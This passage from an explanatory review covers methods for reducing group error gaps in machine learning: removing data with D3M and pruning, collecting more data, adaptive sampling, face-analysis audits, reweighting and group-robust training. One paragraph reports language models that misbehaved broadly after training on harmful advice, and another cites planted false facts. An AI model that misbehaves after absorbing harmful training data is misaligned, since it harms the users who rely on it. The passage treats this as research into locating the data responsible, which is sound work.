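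The gains over standard training would probably look smaller against a stronger baseline. Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings for standard training carefully, and it did far better on Waterbirds and the CelebA hair task than it did in the experiments by Jain and colleagues. Jain and colleagues used small networks, which for CelebA started from random weights. They also used worst-group accuracy to decide when to stop training for balancing, reweighting and group-robust training, but not for standard training or D3M, which probably favoured balancing. The comparison with balancing is therefore more informative than the 44-point gain over standard training on CelebA-Blond.

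### Finding groups that nobody has recorded

Often even the validation set has no group labels. No method can solve this problem in general, because one could always define the model's mistakes as a group, on which its accuracy would be zero. Jain and colleagues assume that the groups people care about can be detected from the attribution scores. If a model relies mainly on one set of training images to recognise old men and on another to recognise old women, validation images of the two groups will have different patterns of scores.

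Their variant, Auto-D3M, handles one class at a time. It arranges the scores in a table with a row for each validation image and a column for each training image, then finds the direction along which the rows vary most (the first principal component). It splits the validation images into two provisional groups by their position along that direction. Jain and colleagues set the dividing point so that the group with lower accuracy held 35% of the class's validation images. D3M then runs as before, using these groups in place of recorded ones.

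Auto-D3M did slightly better than the labelled version on CelebA-Age but 6 points worse on Waterbirds and CelebA-Blond. The MultiNLI result depended on some human help, because Jain and colleagues inspected the components and picked the one that separated sentences with negation from those without.

They also applied the method to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with no recorded groups. In the red wolf class, the leading component separated animals by coat colour. Standard training correctly classified only 22.6% of the wolves with red coats. Auto-D3M raised this to 39.3%, and D3M with groups assigned by hand raised it to 52.4%. Overall ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 0.3 points from 64.0% in both cases. However, each class has only 50 test images, so a few wolves account for much of the difference between the two versions.

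### Wrong labels among the removed images

CelebA records many features besides age and sex, and Jain and colleagues used them to see which kinds of images had the most negative scores. The worst categories included young people with grey hair and old people with bushy eyebrows or stubble. A large fraction of the images in these categories were mislabelled. Removing every image in the five worst categories raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA-Age from 56.7% to 68.4%, about the same as balancing.

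If many of the harmful examples have wrong labels, correcting the labels might work as well as removing the examples, and it would keep the images. This depends on which label is wrong. Jain and colleagues mention one such error, platinum blond hair recorded as grey. Correcting the hair colour would not change the model, because the model learns only from the image and the age label. Correcting a wrong age label, however, turns a misleading example into a useful one, which helps most when the group has few examples.

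Some harmful examples already have correct labels, so relabelling can't fix them, but removing them can help. For example, a correctly labelled photograph of an old man can still strengthen a model's association between being male and being old. In other cases nobody knows the right label, as when a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Researchers do not seem to have compared how correcting wrong labels and deleting the mislabeled examples affect group error rates. *Data Pruning* (2026), a review of experiments that remove training data, describes work in which discarding examples flagged by a label-error detector improved models more than discarding random ones. It also notes that few such experiments add label errors deliberately, which is needed to know which flagged labels were wrong. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset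 Generation* (2026) changes training labels to show how label bias affects a prediction about one person, but it is meant for auditing individual decisions, not repairing the model. A fair test would find the examples with wrong age labels among those D3M flags, correct them in one copy of the data, delete them in another, and compare the two retrained models.

### How a few examples can teach the wrong rule

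Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, provide some of the best evidence that a small number of examples can cause most of the errors. They added a line through the centre of 100 training images from a single class in the image collection CIFAR-10, or 0.2% of the training set. They then tested the network on images of a second class with the same line added.

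The result depended on which 100 images Mulchandani and Kim marked. They ranked images by the size of a network's error early in training, a common measure of difficulty. When they marked the easiest images, the network relied on the line at first but no longer did by the end of training. When they marked the hardest, the finished network assigned almost every marked image of the second class to the first. The network can learn from the object itself when an easy image shows it clearly, but in a hard image, using the line is a simpler way to reduce the error.

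The same pattern appeared in photographs of people. In a version of CelebA where the task was to tell men from women, 10% of the men in the training data wore glasses and none of the women did, so the network performed badly on women with glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the images of men with glasses improved accuracy on those women considerably. Removing up to 97% of the images of men with glasses, starting with the easiest, brought no improvement. The number of misleading examples therefore mattered much less than which ones remained, which is a serious objection to removing them at random.

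In a case like this, a developer doesn't need to know who wears glasses. The misleading images are spread evenly across all levels of difficulty, so removing a small share of the hardest images in each class also removes the harmful ones. The same method fails on Waterbirds, where the background makes most majority images easy. The hardest images are mainly birds on unusual backgrounds, and these are the images most needed for training. Mulchandani and Kim used group labels for the training data to remove hard images only from the groups where bird and background match. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds, and a similar procedure raised it from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI.

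NC State (2025), the researchers' university, announced that the technique avoids "significant adverse effects". This fits the experiment with glasses, where overall accuracy hardly changed. But on Waterbirds, average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell from 98.1% to 92.5%, so the improvement came with lower accuracy on the majority groups.

Difficulty is an unreliable guide to which examples to remove, even when developers keep a large part of the data. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of choosing a subset on ten data sets with known spurious correlations. When they kept 40% of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 74.6% with the hardest images, 58.2% with random ones and 30.2% with the easiest. On the CelebA hair task the order was reversed, with 38.3%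 for the hardest images, 58.9% for random ones and 79.0% for the easiest. A hard example may come from a minority group, have a wrong label or be too unusual to be useful for training, and a single difficulty score does not distinguish between these cases.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) choose which examples to keep by measuring two kinds of difficulty. They train one network to rely more heavily on any shortcut by repeatedly giving more weight to the examples it already classifies well. They then train a second network to learn what the first does not capture. An example with a high average loss in the first network probably lacks the shortcut, and its loss in the second indicates how hard the real signal is to learn. The method keeps examples without the shortcut first, then fills the remaining places with other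 examples chosen by their loss in the second network.

With 10% of the training data and no group labels, this method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 81.2% to 91.9%. The gain was larger on a task that pairs types of car with misleading backgrounds, from 66.0% to 84.3%. A random selection balanced with group labels did slightly better on Waterbirds, at 92.7%, so the main advantage of the more elaborate method is that it doesn't need those labels. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by about 5 points, much as it did for Mulchandani and Kim.

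### Removing examples with little influence on fairness

Wang, Wang and Liu (2022), in *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*, also use attribution to decide what to remove, but for a different purpose than D3M. They start with a model trained under a fairness constraint, a penalty that grows when the model accepts members of one group more often than members of another. They estimate how much each training example affects that penalty, discard the examples with the smallest effect in either direction, and retrain with the penalty in place. The remaining examples are those that most influence the gap, including any that widen it.

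A simple case in their paper shows why this might help. The model accepts anyone whose value on a single feature is above zero. The examples with the least influence on the constraint lie close to zero, and giving them less weight moves the cutoff and brings the groups' acceptance rates closer together.

On Adult, a set of census records often used to predict income, keeping 20% to 40% of the data gave the best combination of accuracy and fairness. With less than 10%, the gap between men and women grew again. The trade-off was about as good as that of an existing method that enforces equal acceptance rates without discarding data. Removal also reduced the gap on CelebA and on a collection of online comments, but on the comments the model's predictions became uninformative once less than a fifth of the data remained.

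These experiments measure acceptance rates, which reveal little about errors. If 30% of one group and 20% of another truly qualify for a loan, a model that makes no mistakes will accept the two groups at different rates, and making the rates equal would require wrong decisions. Wang and colleagues show that attribution can find examples relevant to a chosen fairness rule, but their results do not show that removing data narrows gaps in error rates.

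### Noise, cost and the validation set

TRAK's scores are estimates, and D3M uses their signs to choose which examples to remove. Record 3 in the invented table has a combined score of +0.03, so a small error in either group average could make it negative. Averaging over many models reduces the error from chance in training, but not the error from assuming that the examples' effects add up. For example, if two nearly identical images both lead a model to learn the wrong rule, removing only one changes little. Both may therefore have scores near zero, even though removing them together would help.

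*GUDA* (2026), which studies image-generating models, measures the influence of a group of examples directly instead of adding up individual scores. It defines that influence as the difference between a model trained on all the data and one trained without the group. Retraining gives the most dependable answer but requires a full training run for every group tested, so *GUDA* also considers an approximation that makes an existing model "unlearn" the group.

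Trying to undo the effect of training examples without retraining the model can fail. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) found that influence functions, an older family of attribution methods, could not remove the spurious correlations that deleted examples had caused. D3M avoids this problem because it uses its scores only to choose which examples to remove, then trains a new model.

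Better evidence that the highest-ranked examples matter comes from *DATE-LM* (2025), a set of tests of attribution for language models. Its training data includes false facts, such as the claim that an Italian cheese comes from Canada. Removing the ten examples that attribution ranked as most influential for each subject, then retraining, reduced the rate of false answers more than removing examples chosen by simpler methods. But this test concerns a few planted errors with an obvious effect, and D3M may have to rank thousands of examples with small individual effects.

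This method takes much more computation than balancing. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same work, specifies 100 models, each trained on half of the data. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, that is equivalent to 50 ordinary training runs before the final one. The method also requires computing gradients for every training and validation example. Balancing requires only a single run on a smaller data set. The extra computation is modest for a few thousand bird photographs but could rule the method out for a large model, unless a less demanding attribution technique gives good enough scores.

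D3M also depends heavily on the validation set. With 133 images from the worst group, as in Waterbirds, an accuracy of 58% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. With 20 images, the standard error would be 11 points, and a single mislabelled image would make up 5% of that group's average score. A group with no validation examples has no weight in the formula, so D3M could remove the training examples that group depends on. If the validation labels share the training labels' bias, examples that repeat the bias will score better, and D3M may mark correct ones for removal.

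These limits matter most for very small groups. A group that is scarce in the training data is usually scarce in the validation data too, so its scores are the least reliable.

### Harm from removing data for other reasons

Developers also remove training data to save computing time, and this can make a model less fair. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) explains that adding random data reduces errors so slowly that cutting an error rate from 3% to 2% can take ten times as much data. If many examples are redundant, a developer could discard them and train on far fewer without losing accuracy.

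Sorscher and colleagues found that the best examples to keep depend on the size of the original data set. Hard examples are more useful when data are plentiful, because the model learns the basic pattern easily and needs the unusual cases. When data are scarce, easy examples are more useful, and keeping only the hardest does worse than keeping a random selection. They derived this for a simple linear model and confirmed it with networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their theory does not deal with groups of people, but it suggests that a single rule applied to a whole data set may be wrong for one group when the set has many examples from the majority and very few from a minority whose pattern differs.

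*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared several methods of removing training data for efficiency, measuring accuracy on the worst class as well as on average. One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the examples on which a network's confidence varies most during training. It had the best average accuracy of the methods tested with one network on CIFAR-100. By the time it had cut the data to 10%, however, it had removed some classes entirely. These tended to be the classes on which the original model was least accurate. High accuracy on the easier classes kept the average high despite complete failure on the removed ones.

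The data-pruning method DRoP sets the number of examples it keeps from each class in proportion to the class's error rate on held-out data, then discards the rest at random. Suppose two classes have 1,000 examples each, with error rates of 10% and 30%. To keep 1,000 examples in total, DRoP keeps 250 from the first class and 750 from the second. When half of CIFAR-100 was removed this way, accuracy on the worst class rose from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than 6%.

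A calculation in the same paper shows why equal class sizes may not be the fairest choice. Each example is a single number, and the two classes follow bell curves centred on −1 and +1, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. If the classes are equal in size, the boundary with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the first class and 12.1% of the second. If the second class has twice as many examples, the best boundary moves, and both error rates become 9.1%. The average of the two rates rises slightly, from about 8.5%, but the higher rate falls.

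DRoP also raises doubt about whether selecting individual examples helps. Random removal with suitable quotas was usually fairer than the more elaborate methods, and some of those methods improved when Vysogorets and colleagues kept their class proportions but chose the examples within each class at random. This does not refute targeted removal, because the methods they tested rank examples by difficulty or uncertainty, and none estimates, as D3M does, how an example affects a particular group. Still, anyone proposing a new selection method should compare it with random removal at the same group sizes, as well as with the full data set.

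Content filters carry a similar risk. Developers use them to remove offensive or low-quality material from text and images collected online. A filter that deletes every page containing a slur would also delete pages where members of the targeted group discuss the word or use it among themselves, so the model would be trained on less of that group's own writing.

Filtering by content can also miss the examples responsible for a problem. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studied language models that misbehaved broadly after training on harmful advice. Removing the 20% of examples that a safety classifier rated most harmful did not significantly change how often the model misbehaved, and removing a random 20% had little effect. Removing the 20% that attribution identified as most influential reduced the rate to about 40%, compared with almost 55% after removing the least influential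 20%. The study did not measure errors for different groups of people, but it supports choosing examples by their estimated effect on the model rather than by how objectionable they look.

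## The case for collecting more examples from underrepresented groups

No removal method gives group B more than its original 1,000 records. Collecting more records from B gives the model new information about the group and makes B's errors count for more in the average error that standard training minimises. If developers add 3,000 records from B to the invented data, the change that corrected 100 errors in A but caused 90 in B would cause about 360 among B's 4,000 records, so standard training would not make that change.

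Whether the new records lower B's error rate depends on why it is high, and a shortage of examples is only one possible reason.

### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into bias, variance and noise. If the same kind of model were trained many times, each time on a new sample of the same size from the same population, the resulting models would differ because their samples did. For any one person, the main prediction is the one most of these models make, and the optimal prediction is the best anyone could make from the recorded features. Bias, in the statistical sense rather than the sense of prejudice, is the error of the main prediction relative to the optimal one. Variance is how often the individual models depart from the main prediction. Noise is the error that even the optimal prediction makes,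 because people with identical records can have different outcomes.

Suppose a model predicts which patients will die in hospital, and 80% of the patients with a certain record do die. The optimal prediction for them is death, which is wrong 20% of the time, so the noise is 20%. If 70 of 100 models predict death and 30 predict survival, the main prediction is also death, so the bias is zero and the variance is 30%. The average error of the models is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 80%, or 38%. With more training examples the models would agree more often, and the error could fall towards 20%, but no further without new information about the patients.

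The gap between two groups is then

gap = | difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance |.

When predictions are scored only as right or wrong, noise and variance are weighted so that the parts add up exactly. In the hospital example, noise contributes 8 of the 38 points and variance contributes 30. Differences between groups can also cancel out. A group with noisier outcomes but more training examples may have the same error rate as another group, and comparing their error rates would then reveal neither problem.

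Each part has a different remedy. More examples reduce variance. More informative features reduce noise, as when a blood test helps distinguish patients who will die from those who will survive. A more flexible model reduces bias, for example when a straight line fits the pattern in group A but the pattern in group B is curved.

Chen and colleagues prove that if the noise differs between two groups, a model can have equal expected errors for both only if it gets new information or has some bias or variance that the best possible model would not have. Many fairness methods add such bias or variance, which makes predictions worse for the group with the lower error. Chen and colleagues think this is hard to defend in medicine, where a worse prediction can injure a patient. Their main argument for collecting data is that it takes money and time but does not require making predictions less accurate.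 They assume that the labels are correct.

### Income, hospital deaths and book reviews

To forecast what more examples would achieve, Chen and colleagues trained models on larger and larger portions of a data set and fitted a curve to each group's error:

error = α*n*^(−β) + δ,

where *n* is the number of training examples. The part α*n*^(−β) shrinks as *n* grows, and δ is the bias and noise that would remain with unlimited data. A developer can extend the two groups' curves to estimate the future gap before paying for any new records.

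They applied this to Adult, the census data, with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The model had to identify people who earned more than $50,000. It missed 38.8% of the men who did and 44.8% of the women, an equal opportunity gap of 6 percentage points. False alarms were more common for men, at 11.1% compared with 3.3% for women. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced the gap in missed cases by 40%, which is a good argument for collecting more data before sacrificing accuracy for fairness. But they forecast that even with unlimited data, the gap in missed cases would still be about 4 points and the gap in false alarms about 8, almost unchanged.

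Noise may explain much of the remaining gap. One method estimated the unavoidable error at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, though another gave overlapping ranges. Chen and colleagues also looked for subgroups with unusually large gaps. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. They suggest that the recorded features may predict managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, dividing "manager" into more specific jobs could help more than adding more managers to the data.

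Chen and colleagues' study of hospital deaths used the notes of 25,879 adults in intensive care at a Boston hospital. The model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up about 3% of the data, and least accurate for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other", who made up about 15%. White patients made up about 71%, so a group's size was a poor guide to its error rate. Error fell in every group as the training set grew, and some of the gaps narrowed. Among cancer patients, however, error rates still ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and the learning curves suggested that adding more patients of the same kind would not help much. The researchers recommended recording more about each patient instead, such as laboratory results.

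Book reviews gave the clearest case for more examples. The model predicted a reviewer's star rating from the review's text, and only 18% of the 13,244 reviews were of books by women. Its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual rating, was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. The fitted curves levelled off at almost the same value for both, so Chen and colleagues concluded that targeted collection might eliminate the gap. They then fixed the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that number to an equal number. The error on women's books fell well below the error on men's. But this test also left out most of the reviews of men's books, so it combined adding data with removing it.

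All three studies simulated data collection by holding back records and then adding them back. Newly collected records would come from a later date and perhaps from other places, so the forecasts are most reliable when a developer can collect more data from the original source.

### A formula for each group's error

The curves fitted by Chen and colleagues treat each group separately. But a model trained on everybody can learn about group B from A's records, and Rolf and colleagues add a term for this:

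error of group *g* = σ_g² *n*_g^(−*p*) + τ_g² *n*^(−*q*) + δ_g.

Here *n*_g is the number of training examples from the group and *n* is the total across all groups. The floor δ_g is the error that would remain however much data these sources supplied. The constants σ_g and τ_g set the size of the group term and the total term, and the exponents *p* and *q* set how quickly these terms shrink.

For example, suppose pay rises by the same amount per year of experience in two regions but starts higher in one. Records from both regions help to estimate the yearly rise, so they reduce the total term. Only a region's own records help to estimate its starting pay, so only they reduce its group term. Training a separate model for each region would eliminate the total term. If the regions did not differ, there would be no group term, and it would not matter where the records came from.

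To see what the formula implies, suppose that in the invented data

error = 2/√(group count) + 3/√(total count) + 0.04.

At the start, B's error rate is 13.3%, of which 6.3 points come from the small number of examples from B, 3.0 points from the total number of examples, and 4.0 points from the floor. The table shows the error rates in per cent after various changes to the training set. The overall rate is calculated by assuming that nine out of ten users belong to A.

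| Change | Records from A | Records from B | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9.1 | 13.3 | 9.5 |
| Add 3,000 from A | 12,000 | 1,000 | 8.5 | 13.0 | 8.9 |
| Add 3,000 in the existing mix | 11,700 | 1,300 | 8.5 | 12.2 | 8.8 |
| Add 3,000 from B | 9,000 | 4,000 | 8.7 | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| Add 8,000 from B | 9,000 | 9,000 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Cut A at random to 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 17.0 |

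Adding 3,000 records from B reduces the gap from 4.2 points to about 1 and slightly lowers A's error. Adding the same number from A barely changes B's error. Overall error is nearly the same either way, so a developer who tracked only that figure would see no reason to prefer records from B. A second batch of 3,000 records from B would help less, lowering its error by only one more point, to 8.8%.

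Cutting A to 1,000 records closes the gap but raises the error for both groups. Collecting 8,000 records from B also closes it, with an error rate less than half as high. This is a strong argument for collecting more data where the formula holds.

The formula cannot settle the dispute with advocates of removal, however, because it assumes that extra data never do harm. Its group term and total term both fall as the counts rise, so by the formula, discarding records can never lower the error. In practice, removal can lower a group's error, but only where the majority's data mislead the model, as in Waterbirds. Rolf and colleagues found an exception to their formula in skin-lesion images, where leaving out one source improved results on the others. A developer can test for this harm by training on increasing numbers of A's records while keeping B's fixed; if B's error rises, the formula does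 not apply.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five data sets, allowing each group its own exponents, and found large differences. In a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, a group's error depended almost entirely on how many examples of that group there were, with exponents close to 0.5. At that rate, halving the group term takes about four times as many examples. In the skin-lesion images, the exponent for patients aged 55 and over was 0.20, so halving their group term would take 32 times as many images. Younger patients' results improved with images from either age group. In the three non-image data sets (income, online courses and book ratings), the total term was larger than the group term at first and fell faster. Some of the early improvement therefore came from having more records of any kind, which weakens the case for targeting one group.

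### How to divide a fixed budget

Suppose developers can collect a fixed number of records and choose how many come from each group. Under the formula, matching each group's share of the population does not give the lowest overall error, even when both groups are equally hard to learn. Many developers would make this choice, taking 10% of the records from a group that makes up 10% of the users.

Since the total is fixed, only the group terms depend on how the developers divide it. If group *g* makes up a share γ_g of the population and α_g of the training data, its group term contributes γ_g σ_g² (α_g *n*)^(−*p*) to the overall error. At the best division, moving one record from A to B must bring no further gain, so the last record from each group must reduce the overall error by the same amount. That amount is proportional to γ_g σ_g² α_g^(−(*p*+1)). Setting it equal across groups gives

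α_g = (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(*p*+1)) / Σ (γ_h σ_h²)^(1/(*p*+1)),

where the sum runs over all groups *h*. With equal constants and an exponent of 0.5, a group with 10% of the population should supply 0.1^(2/3) / (0.1^(2/3) + 0.9^(2/3)) of the sample, or about 19%. The small group gets more than its population share because its next record teaches the model more than another record from a group that already has thousands. If the small group is harder to learn, its share rises further. With σ² four times as large for B as for A, the formula gives B about 37%.

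In the invented data, a sample of 10,000 with 19% from B would have an error of 9.2% in A and 11.6% in B, compared with 9.1% and 13.3% before. The overall error would fall only from 9.53% to 9.46%. An even split would bring both groups, and therefore the overall error, to 9.8%, the lowest error possible for the worse-served group with 10,000 records. Developers can therefore favour B considerably without raising the overall error much. Rolf and colleagues found the same in experiments that varied the groups' shares while keeping the total constant. Across a wide middle range, the overall error changed little, although the groups' own errors changed considerably. The overall error rose sharply only near the extremes, such as when patients aged 55 and over supplied less than a fifth of the skin-lesion images.

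The hard part is estimating the constants. Rolf and colleagues tested this on book reviews, with history and fantasy as the groups. They drew a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each genre, fitted the formula and calculated the split that should minimise the error for the worse-served genre. They then drew a new training set in those proportions and repeated the procedure with ten different pilot samples.

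The calculated divisions were unstable. The recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new training set of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for 40,000 reviews, eight times the size of the pilot. Many combinations of constants fit a small sample about equally well, but their forecasts diverge as the planned data set grows. Even so, the calculated divisions gave a lower average error for the worse-served genre than equal shares or population shares did, without raising the overall error. Rolf and colleagues advise treating such a forecast as one consideration among several. A cautious developer might collect a modest batch and refit the curves before deciding on the next.

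### Collecting from the group with the highest error

Adaptive sampling makes that decision continually, so nobody has to forecast the best division in advance. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, describe a simple version:

1. Train an initial model.
2. Measure its loss for each group on a separate comparison set.
3. Draw a new labelled example from the group with the highest loss and use it to adjust the model.
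4. Repeat the measurement and the draw until the budget runs out, then average all the versions of the model.

The aim is to make the highest group loss as low as possible. This differs from equalizing the groups' losses, which can be done by making predictions worse for the better-served group, as cutting A to 1,000 records did. Under Abernethy and colleagues' rule, a group may lose accuracy only if the worst-served group gains.

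They prove that, after *T* steps, the expected loss of the worst-served group is at most

best achievable loss + *WL*/√*T* + 2*R*.

The constant *W* describes the range of models considered, and *L* describes how steeply the loss can change. The term *WL*/√*T* halves when the number of steps, *T*, quadruples. *R* is the possible error in measuring group losses on the comparison set. It depends on the group with the fewest examples there, and adding training examples does not reduce it. A developer who collects thousands of new training records but checks group B on only 20 could keep sampling from the wrong group. The proof also requires a convex loss, which roughly means the loss has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. Logistic regression meets this condition, but deep networks do not.

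Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, handle the uncertainty more carefully. Their method draws two examples at a time from the chosen group, one for training and one for measuring error, so only half the examples are used for training. It chooses the group with the highest plausible loss, calculated as the current estimate plus a margin that is larger for groups with fewer measurements. It also guarantees every group a minimum number of draws, so that an unlucky early estimate cannot exclude a group permanently. They prove that, for a particular class of problems, no other method could do substantially better.

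An artificial example in their paper shows why equal numbers of examples from each group may not be best. Two groups each contain two classes, whose centres are twice as far apart in one group (the easier one to classify) as in the other. The best dividing lines for the two groups are at right angles, but the model is limited to one straight line. Accuracy for whichever group fared worse was highest when the easier group supplied about 23% of the training examples. An even split would have moved the line too close to the easier group's best line.

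Adaptive sampling works less well when a group's error is mostly noise. If no available feature predicts B's outcomes well, B will always have the highest loss, and the method will take all its new examples from B for little benefit. Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest drawing some of the examples from the whole population instead. Shekhar and colleagues note a related limit to their analysis. Their proof that some mix of groups gives equal errors assumes that the best model for each group does better on that group than on any other. That assumption may fail when one group is much easier to classify than the others.

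Both methods also assume that developers can get a labelled example from any group at any time. A company that pays people to label stored images can come close to this. A hospital has to find willing patients and may wait years for their outcomes, so it would have to collect examples in batches and decide after each batch which group to sample next.

### Face analysis after *Gender Shades*

Some of the best-known evidence from commercial products comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two existing collections of test faces, so an average over either collection would hide poor results on darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled photographs of 1,270 members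 of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified their skin type, and women with darker skin made up 21.3% of the set.

In the spring of 2017, the products' overall error rates ranged from 6.3% to 12.1%. The rates were 20.8% to 34.7% for women with darker skin and at most 0.8% for men with lighter skin. Differences in photographic quality between countries could not fully account for this gap. Within the South African photographs, which had consistent lighting and poses, Microsoft's product made errors only on women with darker skin, for whom its error rate was 23.8%.

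In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions, and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The table gives error rates in per cent. The 2017 figures come from Buolamwini and Gebru and the others from Raji and Buolamwini.

| Product | Women with darker skin, 2017 | Women with darker skin, 2018 | Men with lighter skin, 2018 |
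|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 | 0.0 |

Error rates for women with darker skin fell by 18 to 30 percentage points in the three audited products, while those for men with lighter skin stayed the same or fell slightly. Overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points, whereas removing biased data often reduces average accuracy.

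It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from new data. Microsoft reported that it had expanded and revised its training and test data, begun collecting more data focused on skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier itself, but it did not separate the effects of these changes. It reported up to a twentyfold reduction in errors for people with darker skin, somewhat more than the roughly fourteenfold reduction for women with darker skin in the independent test. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for women with darker skin, far below the 17.0% in the table, because it counted only predictions made with at least 99% confidence. Amazon and Kairos are an imperfect comparison group because nobody had run the same test on their products in 2017, and those products may have improved too.

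Work in dermatology is a more direct test of new data. Daneshjou and colleagues narrowed the gap on darker skin through further training, without the other product changes that complicate the face-analysis results.

Later tests of face analysis show that such an improvement can be limited to one task. *Saving Face* (2020) compared error rates on a different set of faces. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups was only 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, which had also updated its product after an audit, but 19.1 for Clarifai, another vendor. The small gaps were for guessing a person's sex, the task that auditors had publicly tested. On other tasks, the audited companies' products still showed large differences between groups. Developers who collect data to correct one kind of error therefore need to measure the product's other errors separately.

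## The case for reweighting or repeating the examples already held

Reweighting balances the groups without spending time and money to collect 8,000 more records from group B or discarding most of group A's. A developer can keep all 10,000 records in the invented data and count each of B's 1,000 nine times in the average error, which gives the two groups equal weight. The change that corrected 100 errors in A but caused 90 in B would then remove 100 weighted errors but add 810, so training would not make that change. The only new information the method requires is a group label for each training record.

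### Weights, copies and reweighing

Importance weighting is the general form of the idea. It comes from statistics, where researchers use it to estimate an average for one population from a sample of another. The weight of each record is

share its group should have / share its group has in the training data.

To give the groups equal shares, A's weight is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and B's is 0.5/0.1, or 5, the same nine-to-one ratio. The target can also be the mix of people the model will serve. If 30% of a hospital's patients belonged to B, the weights would be 0.78 for A and 3 for B.

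Oversampling repeats records and has much the same effect as reweighting them. Adding eight extra copies of every record from B produces the same average error as giving each one a weight of nine. Developers often draw the copies at random, so one record may appear four times and another fourteen. Sagawa and colleagues instead drew training examples from every group with equal probability, because an earlier study had found this more effective than similar methods.

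These weights correct a group's size but not a link between group and label. Kamiran and Calders addressed that link in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2012). Their method, called reweighing, makes group and label statistically independent without changing any label. The documentation of Holistic AI's software gives the weight as the expected probability of a combination of group and label, divided by its observed probability:

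weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

Suppose doctors diagnosed a disease in 1,800 of group A's 9,000 patients and 100 of group B's 1,000. The overall rate is 19%, so if diagnosis were independent of group, 19% of each group would have been diagnosed.

| Group and label | Actual records | Records under independence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, diagnosed | 1,800 | 1,710 | 0.95 |
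| A, not diagnosed | 7,200 | 7,290 | 1.01 |
| B, diagnosed | 100 | 190 | 1.90 |
| B, not diagnosed | 900 | 810 | 0.90 |

B's weights still add up to 1,000, a tenth of the total, so reweighing gives a small group no more influence on the model than it had before. A developer who also wants both groups to have equal influence must multiply B's weights by nine. The method also gives everyone in the same cell of the table the same weight. Liang, Hsieh and Lee object in *A refined reweighing technique for nondiscriminatory classification* that it uses only sensitive attributes such as sex or ethnicity, and they propose more refined weights.

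### Training on the worst-served group's loss

A group's size is an imperfect guide to how much weight it needs, since a small group may be easy to learn and a large one hard. Group-robust training, in full group distributionally robust optimisation, uses each group's loss instead. It trains the model to make the highest group loss as low as possible.

The algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues devised starts with equal weights for the groups and repeats four steps:

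1. Draw a training example and calculate the model's loss on it.
2. Multiply the weight of the example's group by exp(*η* × loss), where *η* is a small constant.
3. Rescale the groups' weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose the loss is 0.3 on group A and 1.0 on group B, and *η* is 0.1. After one draw from each group, B's weight rises from 50% to 51.7%. After ten draws from each, it would reach 67% if the losses stayed the same. In practice, B's loss falls as its weight grows, and the weights stabilize. The procedure takes less than 5% longer than standard training.

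Sagawa and colleagues compared it with weights that depend only on group size. They tuned every method and stopped its training when worst-group accuracy on validation data was highest. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Data set | Standard training | Weights by group size | Group-robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
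| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Group-robust training lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points compared with standard training. On MultiNLI, fixed weights left the worst group slightly worse off, apparently because they overemphasized the rarest group at the expense of the others. The ranking does not always hold, though, since fixed weights did better on Waterbirds in tests by Idrissi and colleagues.

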